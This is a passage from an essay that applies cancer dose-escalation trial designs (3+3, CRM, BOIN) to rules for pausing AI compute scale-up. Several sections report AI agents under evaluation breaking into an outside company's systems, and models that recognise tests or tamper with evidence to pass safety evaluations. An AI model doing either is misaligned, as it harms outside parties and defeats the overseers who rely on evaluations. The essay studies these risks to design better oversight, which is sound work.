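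The institute recommended that every protocol justify the length of its follow-up, and that follow-up last at least six months for drugs suspected of modifying DNA. It also advised investigators to consider whether they had enough evidence of safety to start a large group of patients on a long course at the same time.

### Counting a patient whose window is still open

A longer window catches more late toxicity, but the trial may have to stop and wait for each cohort to finish it. Cheung and Chappell (2000), in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities*, proposed a way round this, the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM). It extends the continual reassessment method (CRM) so that new patients can join while earlier ones are still under observation. A patient without a DLT counts in proportion to the share of the window completed:

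w = t / T

Here t is the time observed so far and T is the length of the window. A patient who has a DLT counts in full, however early the DLT occurs.

If a patient has gone two weeks of a four-week window without a DLT, the weight is 2/4, or 0.5. If p is the probability of a DLT over the whole window, and a DLT is equally likely at any time in it, the chance of no DLT in the first two weeks is 1 − 0.5p. When p is 30 percent, that chance is 85 percent, compared with 70 percent for getting through all four weeks without one. Two weeks without a DLT are therefore weaker evidence of a low DLT rate than four.

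Now suppose four patients are on the same dose. One has finished the window without a DLT, one is clean after two weeks, one is clean after one week, and the fourth has had a DLT. The probability of this set of results is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (1 − 0.5p) × (1 − 0.25p)

This is largest when p is about 39 percent. Treating the two unfinished patients as clean would have given one in four, or 25 percent, and leaving them out would have given one in two. (The full method also uses results from the other doses.)

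The method can save a lot of time. In Cheung and Chappell's simulations, it shortened a trial that could have taken 12 years to between two and four years. Yin and colleagues reanalysed a pancreatic cancer trial that used the method and finished in 75 weeks. They estimated that waiting for every patient would have extended the trial to 162 weeks.

The simple formula assumes that toxicity is spread evenly over the window, but investigators can change the weights if they expect a different pattern. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials* (van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues, 2020) describes a lung cancer trial with a one-year window, in which the first three months carried half the weight because the team expected about half of the DLTs by then. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a scheme that gave a patient 60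 percent of the weight at eight weeks, 80 percent at twelve weeks and full weight only after a year.

If toxicity comes later than the investigators expect, the weights are too high. With weights that rise evenly over a 24-week window, each fialuridine patient would have counted as a third of a clean result after eight weeks. Ten such patients would have counted as more than three clean results, just before the serious side effects began. The method can also raise doses too aggressively when patients enrol quickly and toxicity comes late, because many of them have had little time to react. Trials therefore often require a minimum observation period before any increase.

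Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest a simple test for whether to wait. The team works out the next dose twice, once as if every unfinished patient will have a DLT and once as if none will. If both calculations give the same dose, waiting would not change the decision.

An elaborate rule is also harder for outsiders to check. Yin and colleagues found that only 5 of 61 trials using the method had published enough detail to reproduce the final analysis. In the pancreatic cancer trial, the rules required two patients to complete at least nine weeks at one dose before anyone received a higher one. But the fifth patient received the higher dose when only one patient had finished the observation period, and the published report did not explain why.

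### What could count as a stopping event for compute

The parties to a compute scheme need to define a stopping event as dose-escalation trials do, by its severity, its cause and the period in which it must occur to count. They can choose from at least three kinds of event, each with a different weakness.

One possible stopping event is a dangerous capability that shows up in tests. Its advantage is that evaluators can see it before anyone is hurt. But while a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is itself a harm, a capability result is closer to a biomarker such as a liver enzyme level, which matters only because of what it may predict. It can be just as ambiguous, since a higher score on a biology or programming test may be a warning sign but is also what the developer was trying to achieve.

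Developers have mostly described these thresholds in words. One of Anthropic's is AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage. In July 2026 the company acknowledged that it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A trial protocol would have a similar gap if it named "severe loss of platelets" but gave no platelet count.

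Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in pace and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling here means two years' progress in one, so a normal ninefold yearly rise in effective compute would become 81-fold. Like "possibly related" in a trial protocol, "plausibly" means the event counts even if nobody can prove the cause.

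In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies. Some of those policies have since changed. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, which leaves a developer free to continue after a stopping event.

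The closest counterpart to a DLT is an unauthorised action by a model during training or testing, because one has already happened. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

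For a gate, this was one stopping event of high severity, because 700 agents, like repeated tests of one model, do not produce 700 independent events. The parties would need a severity scale to express that, and the right-hand column below is one possible version.

| Grade | In a patient | An unauthorised action by a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild; no treatment needed | The model attempts something forbidden and existing controls block it |
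| 2 | Moderate; minor treatment | The attempt succeeds, but only inside the test environment |
| 3 | Severe; may need hospital care | The model reaches outside systems without doing serious damage |
| 4 | Life-threatening; urgent treatment | The model does serious damage, or people must act urgently to regain control |
| 5 | Death | Many people die, or nobody can regain control |

The Hugging Face breach would be at least Grade 3. Cancer trials usually set the threshold for side effects outside the blood at around that grade, but there is good reason to set it at Grade 2 in a compute scheme, because higher-grade events are too harmful to learn about by letting them happen.

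A panel that met on 15 July to decide on a larger run would have had no stopping event on record. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

A developer can nearly always argue that a faulty test set-up caused an incident, and sometimes that will be true. The FDA task force's approach is therefore more appealing here than it was for drugs. For events of Grade 2 or above, the parties could assume that the model caused the event until independent reviewers rule it out. The Institute of Medicine's objection still partly applies, because a scheme that assumed this for every odd log entry would never allow another increase in compute.

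The remaining candidate is a failed safeguard test, in which evaluators get a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. This kind of failure is the easiest to repair, much like the rashes and fevers that the vemurafenib investigators learned to manage. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing capability tests with safeguard tests, so that a model that reaches a given level of danger must have safeguards of matching strength, and development pauses if it doesn't. A capability result would then block the next step only if the safeguards also failed.

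A developer can keep retesting a safeguard until it passes. A weak safeguard with a 30 percent chance of passing any one test has a 66 percent chance of passing at least one of three. The parties should therefore record every attempt and ask for a new series of tests after each repair.

### How long to watch a model

The observation window for a compute scheme should begin during training, since a model can act before its training is finished. It should continue for some time after people start using the model, because users and developers keep finding new ways to get more out of it.

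If the window is six months and a model has been in use for two, the formula would count it as a third of a clean result. That fraction is of little use with only one model at each scale. The useful part of the method is its principle that an unfinished window is not a clean result. The test for whether to wait also nearly always gives a reason to finish the window, because a single stopping event blocks the next step in a compute scheme, whereas one more DLT in a trial with many patients may not change the next dose.

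Calendar time is also a poor measure if hardly anyone uses the model. The lung cancer investigators had a similar problem with patients who missed part of their treatment. If a patient took less than 80 percent of the drug and had no dose-limiting toxicity, the team counted follow-up only until the last day of full treatment. A developer that left a model idle on a server for six months should likewise get no credit for that time. The parties could require both a minimum number of months and a minimum amount of work done by the model with its normal tools and permissions.

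### When a model recognises the test

Patients' reports of pain may depend on what they expect, but an upcoming blood test doesn't raise their platelet count. AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic wrote in July that it cannot guarantee it will always meet its own safety recommendations on sabotage, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It also expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and says analysts should then carefully consider whether a model has tampered with the key evidence.

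The possibility that a model can recognise a test weakens good results more than bad ones, because a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test. Dangerous behaviour in a test is still evidence that the model can behave that way.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and their test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and never condemns a safe one. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

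(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 percent

If half of all dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test misses 55 percent of dangerous models, and a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to about 12 percent. Models that recognise the test pass every time, so repeating it can't lower that chance below 11 percent.

Evaluators can reply that they can use more than one kind of test. Anthropic expects a strong safety argument to combine several kinds of evidence, including what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what monitoring inside the company has found. It also plans to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. If two further kinds of evidence each miss half of all dangerous models, and the misses are independent, clean results on all three lower the chance of danger from 12 percent to about 3 percent.

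That gain depends on the checks being independent. If the models that recognise the test can also defeat the other two checks, the figure stays at about 11 percent. The fialuridine doctors saw their patients every week or two, but frequent checks helped little while the enzyme levels they relied on barely changed.

Some kinds of evidence are more independent than others. Interpretability doesn't rely on the model's behaviour in a test, though researchers may misread what they find. Records of ordinary work show how the model behaves when it has less reason to suspect a test, but they may reveal a harmful action only after it has happened. Anthropic wants to use AI to search the logs of its development work, but an AI built the same way as the model under test might share that model's faults.

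The parties could have one team train a model with a known dangerous tendency and ask other teams to find it, each using a different kind of evidence. They would learn how often each kind fails to reveal a tendency and whether different kinds fail on the same ones, but only for tendencies that someone had thought to plant.

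## Deciding by a fixed rule: the 3+3 design

Once investigators have defined a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) and chosen how long to watch for it, they need a rule that turns the results into a decision. The best-known rule is the 3+3 design. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces it to a chapter from a clinical pharmacology course held in Brussels in May 1972. Investigators who follow it take these steps:

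1. Treat three patients at the starting level and watch them for the full period.
2. If none of the three has a DLT, move up one level and treat three new patients there.
3. If one of the three has a DLT, treat three more at the same level. Move up only if none of the new patients has one, which makes one DLT in six.
4. If two or more patients at a level have DLTs, whether out of three or six, stop escalating.
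5. Go back to the level below. If only three patients have received that dose, treat three more. If no more than one of the six has a DLT, declare that level the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Otherwise go down another level and do the same.

Some trials skip the last step and immediately declare the level below to be the MTD. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016) analysed both versions in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs*.

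### One trial through four levels

Silva, Yap and colleagues (2021), in *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?*, list the results of 22 real trials that used the 3+3 design. One of them, by Tevaarwerk and colleagues, went as follows:

| Dose level | DLTs in the first three patients | DLTs in the next three | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | Move up |
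| 2 | 1 | 0 | Move up |
| 3 | 0 | – | Move up |
| 4 | 3 | – | Stop |

The investigators recommended level 3. They had good reason to reject level 4, because even a dose with a 30 percent DLT rate would cause DLTs in all three patients less than 3 percent of the time. The evidence for level 3 was much weaker. Only three patients had received it, so the investigators apparently recommended it without treating three more. If the true DLT rate at level 3 had been 50 percent, treating three more patients would have revealed the problem half the time.

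Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, treat this last step as part of the standard design, while Braun writes that investigators rarely, if ever, go back down. The 22 trials suggest that practice is mixed. In nine of them, fewer than six patients received the recommended dose during escalation, though in three of those nine, more patients were later treated at that dose.

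### The chance of moving up

Let p be the probability of a DLT at the current level, and suppose that patients react independently. The investigators move up if none of the first three patients has a DLT, which has probability (1 − p)³. They also move up if exactly one of the first three has a DLT and none of the next three does. Any of the three could be the one who reacts, so this has probability 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³. Adding the two gives

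chance of moving up = (1 − p)³ × [1 + 3p(1 − p)²]

If p is 0.2, for example, the chance is 0.512 × 1.384, or about 71 percent.

| True DLT probability | Chance of moving up | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 83% |

Investigators following the 3+3 rule move up from a dose that causes a DLT in half of all patients about one time in six. The fimepinostat investigators may have made this mistake at their highest dose. Investigators also stop 29 percent of the time at a dose with a 20 percent DLT rate, which most cancer trials would accept.

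The risk of stopping too early builds up over a trial, because each level must pass before the dose can rise. Suppose a trial has five levels with true DLT rates of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent, and the investigators want the dose with a rate of 25 percent, which is the fifth. Multiplying the chances of moving up shows that 51 percent of such trials would reach the fifth level, and 31 percent of all the trials would find it acceptable. The other 69 percent would recommend a lower dose.

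This is why the 3+3 design usually leads to a dose with a DLT rate well below the 33 percent that people often mistake for its target. Braun puts the rate at about 22 percent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a range of 17 to 26 percent if investigators never return to a lower dose, and about 17 percent if they do.

### Why the rule lasted

A doctor can learn the 3+3 design in a few minutes and apply it without a computer. *AplusB*, which presents a web application for studying designs of this type, attributes part of their appeal to not needing a model of how toxicity depends on dose. Doctors often feel that the newer model-based designs choose the next dose in a black box.

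The alternatives also lacked practical support for a long time. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 722 papers on the statistics of early cancer trials in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*. They note that many proposed designs lack usable software, that safety boards may not know them, and that most evidence of their advantages comes from simulations. An investigator with 20 patients and no statistician could reasonably prefer a rule that everyone on the ward understands.

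### What statisticians object to

*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* reports an overwhelming consensus among statisticians that the 3+3 design is not the best way to find the MTD. One complaint is that investigators can't set the target toxicity rate. *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design* (2008) gives the example of a patient with metastatic pancreatic cancer, who may accept more toxicity than a patient with newly diagnosed late-stage prostate cancer. The 3+3 design treats both the same way. Investigators can change the design's numbers, but this gives them only a few fixed targets to choose from. For instance, treating four patients at a time and moving up a dose on two DLTs in eight patients raises the target to between 25 and 31 percent.

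An adjustable target helps only if someone has a good reason to choose a particular value. *Untenable Dosing* (Frankel, Chung and colleagues, 2020) argues that trials that target a set DLT rate, most commonly 25 percent, generally lack a basis for that number.

Statisticians also object that the decision at each level uses only the results from that level. Suppose one trial has had no DLTs at its first three levels, and another has had one DLT in six patients at each. If both then have one DLT in the first three patients at level 4, the 3+3 design requires the same next step in both, although the second trial has more reason for caution.

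The 3+3 design also often selects a dose that is too low. Silva and colleagues re-analysed their 22 trials with two newer designs and a target DLT rate of 25 percent. The continual reassessment method (CRM) selected the same dose as the original investigators in 12 trials, a higher one in nine and a lower one in one, the Tevaarwerk trial. The other design selected the same dose as the investigators in 14 trials and a higher one in eight. In one trial, the 3+3 design selected a dose at which one patient in 12 had a DLT, although the rate at the next level up was three in 12, equal to the 25 percent target.

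Nobody knows the true MTD in these trials, so the re-analysis can't show that the higher doses were right. A low dose may even be better for drugs whose benefit levels off as the dose rises. But investigators whose rule tends to stop early reach that better dose only by luck, and the same rule will tend to leave them at too low a dose when a drug needs a higher one.

### Protocols that don't say how the rule performs

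Statisticians judge a design by its operating characteristics, such as how often it finds the right dose or overdoses patients across many simulated trials. The table of chances above is a simple example. *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols* (Villacampa, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reviews 106 protocols posted between 2017 and 2023. All of them gave the planned cohort size, but only 15.4 percent adequately reported operating characteristics, even though the reviewers counted partial reports as adequate.

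The 3+3 design was the most common in the sample, used in 42 of the 106 protocols, including 38 of the 58 for cancer trials. Its operating characteristics are among the easiest to calculate, so difficulty can't be the main reason protocols leave them out. Perhaps investigators see no need to justify such a widely used rule. Most of the people who approved these trials could not have learned from the protocol how often the chosen rule goes wrong.

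### How many trials still use it

Model-based designs accounted for only 1.6 percent of phase I trials published between 1991 and 2006, and 5.4 percent of those published between 2008 and 2014, according to *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*. The 3+3 design has become less common since then. Li and colleagues found it in 74 percent of cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022, compared with 88 percent in an earlier review. In the most recent count that Riviere and colleagues cite, 40 percent of protocols from 2021 to 2024 used it.

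The fall from 74 to 40 percent probably overstates the change. Many of the trials published in 2020 began years earlier, and the newer count came from researchers at Sarah Cannon, a network that runs many phase I trials. Targeted Oncology's *A Review of Early-Phase Trial Design in the Era of Project Optimus* (2025) indicates that the researchers set out to study how the FDA's guidance had affected the network's early trials. Hospitals with fewer statisticians may have changed less.

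In the same count, 32 percent of protocols used the 3+3 design's strongest competitor, the Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design, which the FDA designated as fit for purpose in 2021. Investigators using BOIN can choose their target rate, but they still follow a table of decisions drawn up before the trial, which is the feature of the 3+3 design that doctors liked most.

### A counting rule for compute gates

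That feature is also the most useful one for a compute scheme. Before the first run, the parties would write down which results permit a larger run, which require a repeat test and which end the escalation. When one of three patients has a DLT, doctors treat three more and decide based on the total across all six. A similar rule would help a panel that faces a worrying but unclear test result while a developer waits to start its next run. The panel would also have to repeat the test even if the developer had a convincing explanation.

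Writing the rule down doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. When selecting trials, Silva and colleagues excluded 10 of the 34 that used the 3+3 design, six because the investigators had not followed the design and four because they had added a dose after starting. Some of those changes may have been sensible, but in a compute scheme the developer would gain from similar changes, so someone else should apply the rule.

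The 3+3 design's numbers don't suit increases in AI training compute. If the stopping event has a probability of 1 percent, the design stops at only about one in 850 levels. That is acceptable when the event is a treatable side effect, but it doesn't protect against a model escaping its developer's control.

Copying the design would also mean training at least three models at each level. Over ten levels that makes 30 runs, and if each has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 26 percent. Stopping after a single event would not solve the problem, because the parties would still need 69 independent runs at one level to have a 50 percent chance of seeing an event with a probability of 1 percent.

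Counting is more useful for warning signs, which may be common by the time a level is dangerous. Suppose half of all models trained at some level would show a warning sign. The 3+3 design, which uses three to six models, would let the parties move up 17 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they used only one model.

A badly designed repeat would make this worse. If the developer may train a second model whenever the first shows a warning sign, and a clean second model is enough to proceed, the chance of moving up rises from 50 to 75 percent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). In the 3+3 design, the first DLT stays in the count and three more patients must all be free of DLTs, which is much harder. Requiring many clean repeats would help a compute scheme less, because half of the models would show no warning sign the first time and so would not trigger a repeat.

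The parties should therefore repeat only after an ambiguous result, and stop after a clear failure. A result could be ambiguous because a score falls within the margin of error of a threshold, two teams of evaluators disagree, or existing controls blocked a forbidden action before it had any effect. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a clear failure and would have ended the escalation without a repeat, as two DLTs in the first three patients would in a trial.

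### What "treat three more" could mean

In a drug trial, repeating a step means giving the same dose to new people. In a compute scheme, it could mean running new evaluations on the same model, training a new model in the same way, or having another developer do a run at the same scale, each of which would resolve a different uncertainty.

New evaluations require the fewest resources and might take days or weeks. They are useful when the measurement is in doubt, for example because the test environment may have been faulty or the score was close to the threshold. A different team should run them with new tasks, since the original team would probably repeat its mistakes. But new evaluations provide little evidence about whether another training run would produce the same problem.

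To learn that, the developer would have to train the model again with the same methods and data, changing only the random choices made during training. If the problem appears again, it probably comes from the methods. If it doesn't, chance may have played a part, though one model without the problem is weak evidence. A full repeat would be slow and very expensive. If the problem seems to have arisen in a late stage of training, the developer could save most of the cost by repeating only that stage.

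Developers will usually prefer to fix the problem and retrain. That may well be the safest option, but it isn't a repeat, because the new model comes from a different method. A doctor who changed a drug's formula after a DLT could not add the next three patients to the old count. The parties should likewise treat the repaired method as new.

A run by another developer could show whether the danger comes from the scale or only from one company's methods. If two companies see the same warning sign at 10²⁶ FLOP, the parties have a strong reason to hold the limit for everyone. If the second company sees no warning sign, the result is harder to interpret, because its methods may be safer or its tests worse. The second company would also want to find no warning sign if finding one would keep its own limit down.

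Retraining and a second developer's run both create another model at a scale already suspected of being unsafe. Doctors accept a similar risk when they give three more patients a dose that has just harmed one. If the true DLT rate is 30 percent, they can expect about one more DLT. But those patients have agreed to take part and usually recover. The parties to a compute scheme should therefore begin with new evaluations, and allow another training run only if the evaluations are inconclusive and the event was mild enough to risk repeating.

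They could also do what most of the 106 protocols failed to do, and publish how often their rule would go wrong. Suppose a clean result permits the next step, an ambiguous one leads to a single repeat that must be clean, and a clear stopping event or a second ambiguous result ends the escalation. The chance of moving up is then

c + a × r

where c is the chance of a clean result, a is the chance of an ambiguous one and r is the chance that the repeat is clean. At a fairly safe level, c might be 90 percent and a 10 percent. If the repeat is independent of the first result, r is also 90 percent, and the parties would move up 99 percent of the time. At a dangerous level, c might be 40 percent and a 30 percent, with a clear stopping event in the remaining 30 percent. They would then move up 52 percent of the time, or closer to 40 percent if a model that gives one ambiguous result tends to give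 another.

These inputs are invented, and the parties would have to argue about the real ones. But by doing the calculation, they would learn before the first run that their rule lets through about half of the dangerous levels, and they could decide whether to accept that.

One way to improve on this is to use the results from lower levels, which matter more when each level produces only one model. Suppose the parties set a threshold of 20 percent on a test of hacking ability, and models at three successive levels score 2, 6 and 14 percent. From those scores, one would expect the next model to come close to the threshold or pass it, but a counting rule would permit the next step because all three scores are below 20 percent.

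## Deciding by an updated estimate: the continual reassessment method

To use the results from lower levels, investigators have to estimate how fast the risk rises with the dose. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed a design for doing this, the CRM, in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). They argued that investigators in a cancer trial need to find the dose with the target toxicity rate, and that the exact shape of the curve linking dose and toxicity is of little interest. They also argued that, for the patients' sake, investigators should treat people at whichever dose currently looks closest to the target dose.

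### From a set of guesses to the next dose

Investigators who use the CRM take these steps:

1. Choose a target rate for dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), and guess the probability of a DLT at each dose level. Statisticians call this set of guesses the skeleton.
2. Link the guesses with a curve that has one adjustable number, t. In a common version, the probability of a DLT at level i is p_i = s_i^t, where s_i is the guess for that level.
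3. After each cohort, find the value of t that best fits all the results so far, at every level.
4. Give the next cohort the level whose estimated probability is closest to the target.
5. Repeat until the trial reaches its planned size or meets a stopping rule.

All the guesses stay the same when t is 1, fall when t is larger, and rise when it is smaller. A guess of 25 percent becomes about 6 percent when t is 2, and 50 percent when t is 0.5. Because the single number t adjusts every guess, a result at any level changes the estimate at every other level.

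The guesses can come from doctors' experience or from earlier studies. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* describes a leukaemia trial whose investigators based their skeleton on data from China, where doctors already used a closely related form of the drug.

### A worked fit

Take a skeleton of 5, 12, 25, 40 and 55 percent and a target of 25 percent, both from an example in the software guide by Brock, in *Continual Reassessment Method*. Suppose none of three patients has a DLT at level 1, none of three at level 2, and one of three at level 3. For a given t, the probability of these results is proportional to

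(1 − 0.05^t)³ × (1 − 0.12^t)³ × 0.25^t × (1 − 0.25^t)²

This is largest when t is about 1.22. If the investigators used only the results from level 3, the best-fitting t would be about 0.79, the value that makes 0.25^t equal to one-third.

| Level | Prior guess | DLTs so far | Estimate from all levels | Estimate from level 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 of 3 | 3% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 0 of 3 | 8% | 19% |
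| 3 | 25% | 1 of 3 | 18% | 33% |
| 4 | 40% | – | 33% | 48% |
| 5 | 55% | – | 48% | 62% |

With all the data, level 3 is closest to the target and the next cohort stays there. If the estimate used only the data from level 3, leaving out the six patients treated at lower levels without a DLT, level 2 would be closest and the trial would step down.

A worse record at those levels would change the decision. If one of six patients at level 1 and one of six at level 2 had suffered a DLT, the best t would be about 0.72. The estimate for level 3 would then be 37 percent, so the trial would step down to level 2. Under the 3+3 design, investigators would treat three more patients at level 3 in either case.

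Suppose three more patients receive level 3 after the record in the table. If none has a DLT, the estimated DLT rate at level 4 falls to about 25 percent and the trial moves up, as it would under the 3+3 design. If one has a DLT, making two in six, the 3+3 design would end the escalation. Under the CRM, the estimated rate at level 3 would be about 23 percent, and the next patients would still receive that level.

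The estimates are still very uncertain. After the first nine patients, a rough 95 percent interval for the DLT rate at level 3 runs from 1 to 52 percent. The same method gives 2 to 84 percent from the three patients at level 3 alone. Pooling data across levels therefore helps, but only if the assumed curve has roughly the right shape.

### Rules that statisticians added later

In the 1990 version, the first patient received the dose that the investigators guessed was the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Many teams now start lower. In one leukaemia trial, doctors thought the fourth of seven doses was most likely to be the MTD and started at the third.

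The usual ban on skipping levels is important with this design because the updated estimate can favour a much higher dose after only three patients. Brock shows that with the skeleton above, if three patients have no DLTs at level 2, the next cohort goes to level 4. In the leukaemia trial with the Chinese data, three patients had no DLTs at 0.5 milligrams per square metre a day, and the fitted curve then put the highest dose, 6 milligrams, closest to the target of 33 percent. The investigators rejected that twelvefold increase and chose a sixfold one, to 3 milligrams, where one of three patients had a DLT. The trial ended up at 5 milligrams, where four of twelve patients had DLTs, almost exactly the target rate.

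Investigators in another trial, described in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2012), did follow the curve. After six patients had no DLTs at the third of six levels, the investigators moved the next cohort straight to the sixth. Three of the first four patients there had DLTs. The investigators dropped to level 4, where five of six patients had DLTs, and then to level 3, where three of six did. By the end, half of the 22 patients had a DLT.

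Another common rule is never to raise the dose straight after a DLT. Without it, the updated estimates can favour a higher dose even after patients have had DLTs, as happened in a trial with 15 planned levels. The first 16 patients, treated at the first four levels, had no DLTs, and the investigators agreed to jump to level 7. Both patients treated there had DLTs, but the updated estimates still favoured going up to level 9. The investigators had originally guessed that the MTD was around level 10, and the 16 results without DLTs at very low doses outweighed the two DLTs at level 7. They halted the trial, switched to a more flexible curve and a rule that penalised toxicity more heavily, and resumed at level 6. Two of nine patients had DLTs there, and level 6 became the recommended dose.

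People can get round such a rule by changing what counts as a DLT. In a trial of the drug rViscumin, also described in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, the eleventh patient had a DLT and the dose came down. Fifteen patients later there was another DLT, at 4,800 nanograms per kilogram. When the safety committee met to choose the next dose, it reclassified the eleventh patient's DLT because the side effect had resolved the same day. With the revised estimates, it moved the next patient up to 5,600. The trial eventually recommended that dose, so the committee may well have been right. But a developer that wanted a larger training run could ask for an earlier bad result to be reclassified in the same way.

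Investigators can make the method more predictable by working out beforehand which dose would follow each possible set of results in the next few cohorts. Doctors can then object to a strange recommendation before any patient is at risk. They can also overrule the estimate during the trial, as the leukaemia investigators did.

### Capping the chance of an overdose

The CRM treats a dose that seems 8 percentage points too toxic as no worse than one that seems 8 points too mild. Escalation with overdose control is a more cautious design. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define it by a limit on the probability, given the data, that the next dose is above the MTD. Investigators often set that limit at 25 percent.

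They need more than the single best value of t to calculate this probability, so they use Bayesian statistics. They start with a range of plausible values, each with a weight, and increase the weight of those that fit the results well. Suppose the investigators in the worked example start with an exponential distribution for t, the type used in the 1990 paper, with an average of 1. After the nine patients, the probability that the true DLT rate exceeds 25 percent is about 10 percent at level 2, 37 percent at level 3 and 74 percent at level 4. Level 2 is the highest level under the limit, so the next cohort steps down to it, although the fit above kept the trial at level 3.

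This caution makes the right dose harder to find. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* compares seven designs in simulated trials, including a Bayesian one with a 25 percent limit of this kind. That design selected the correct dose less often, especially when the lowest dose was correct, and tended to stop escalating early.

Investigators can also become more cautious gradually. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* proposes a version of overdose control that also uses moderate side effects. A Grade 2 reaction, which is too mild to be a DLT, leads to a smaller next increase than a Grade 1 reaction would.

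### BOIN: an estimate turned into a table

The Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design replaces the fitted curve with two fixed numbers. *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design* (Yuan, Hess and colleagues, 2016) gives these boundaries as about 0.236 and 0.359 for a target DLT rate of 30 percent. Investigators divide the number of DLTs at the current dose by the number of patients treated at that dose. They move up a dose if the result is at or below 0.236, move down if it is at or above 0.359, and otherwise stay.

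The boundaries come from comparing three possible DLT rates: the target, a rate 40 percent lower and a rate 40 percent higher. For a target of 30 percent these are 18, 30 and 42 percent. The lower boundary is the observed rate that fits true rates of 18 and 30 percent equally well:

ln(0.82 / 0.70) / ln[(0.30 × 0.82) / (0.18 × 0.70)] = 0.158 / 0.669 = 0.236

If the observed rate is below the lower boundary, a true rate of 18 percent fits the data better than 30 percent, and the dose is probably too low. The upper boundary separates 30 from 42 percent in the same way. If all three rates are equally likely beforehand, these boundaries minimise the chance of a wrong decision.

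The investigators can print the result as a table before the trial starts:

| Patients at this dose | Move up if DLTs are at most | Stay if DLTs are | Step down if DLTs are at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 |
| 18 | 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 |

With three patients, these decisions are the same as those of the 3+3 design. But the 3+3 design allows at most six patients at a level, while BOIN can continue past six and works with any number of patients. If one of six patients drops out before giving a usable result, the investigators look up the row for five.

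Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trial of 30 patients. Two of the first three patients at level 4 have DLTs, which would end the escalation under the 3+3 design and leave level 3 as the MTD. Under BOIN, the investigators return to level 3, see no further DLTs and try level 4 again. By the end, 5 of the 17 patients at level 4 (29 percent) have had DLTs, and level 4 becomes the MTD. BOIN's designers chose these results, but the example shows how one unlucky cohort can permanently rule out a dose under the 3+3 design.

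During the escalation, BOIN uses only the results at the current dose. With a target of 25 percent, its upper boundary is 0.298, so the trial would move down a level after one DLT in three patients at level 3, regardless of the results at lower levels. BOIN pools results across levels only at the end, when it averages any rates that fall as the dose rises. If two of six patients had DLTs at one dose and one of six at the next dose up, the pooled estimate for both doses would be three in twelve.

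Yuan and a colleague asked the FDA to review BOIN in March 2020. *Statistical Review and Evaluation* (Gao, Fernandes and Klein) reports that the agency's statisticians found technical errors in the derivation published five years earlier and sent three rounds of comments before they were satisfied. The boundaries that investigators already used did not change. One correction was that investigators should lower the dose only when the observed toxicity rate is above the upper boundary, not equal to it. This makes little difference because the observed rate rarely equals the boundary exactly.

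The FDA's *Determination Letter* of December 2021 found this version of BOIN fit for the purpose of finding an MTD. The letter covers only the form in which the three rates start out equally likely, and it leaves companies free to use other methods. It also warns that BOIN may estimate toxicity poorly if side effects come late or if risk doesn't rise steadily with dose, as can happen when doctors combine drugs. In a February talk, Huttunen (2026) still cited the 2021 decision as BOIN's status.

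### How the designs compare in simulations

Statisticians compare designs mostly by simulation, because in a simulated trial they know which dose is right. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, which is about a kidney disease, reports 10,000 simulated trials for each of four sets of true DLT rates. The right dose was a dose with a true DLT rate of 30 percent.

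| True DLT rates at the four doses | 3+3 chose the right dose | CRM chose the right dose | 3+3 chose too high a dose | CRM chose too high a dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 40, 60% | 34.6% | 62.2% | 15.2% | 26.9% |
| 5, 5, 30, 30% | 46.4% | 72.4% | – | – |
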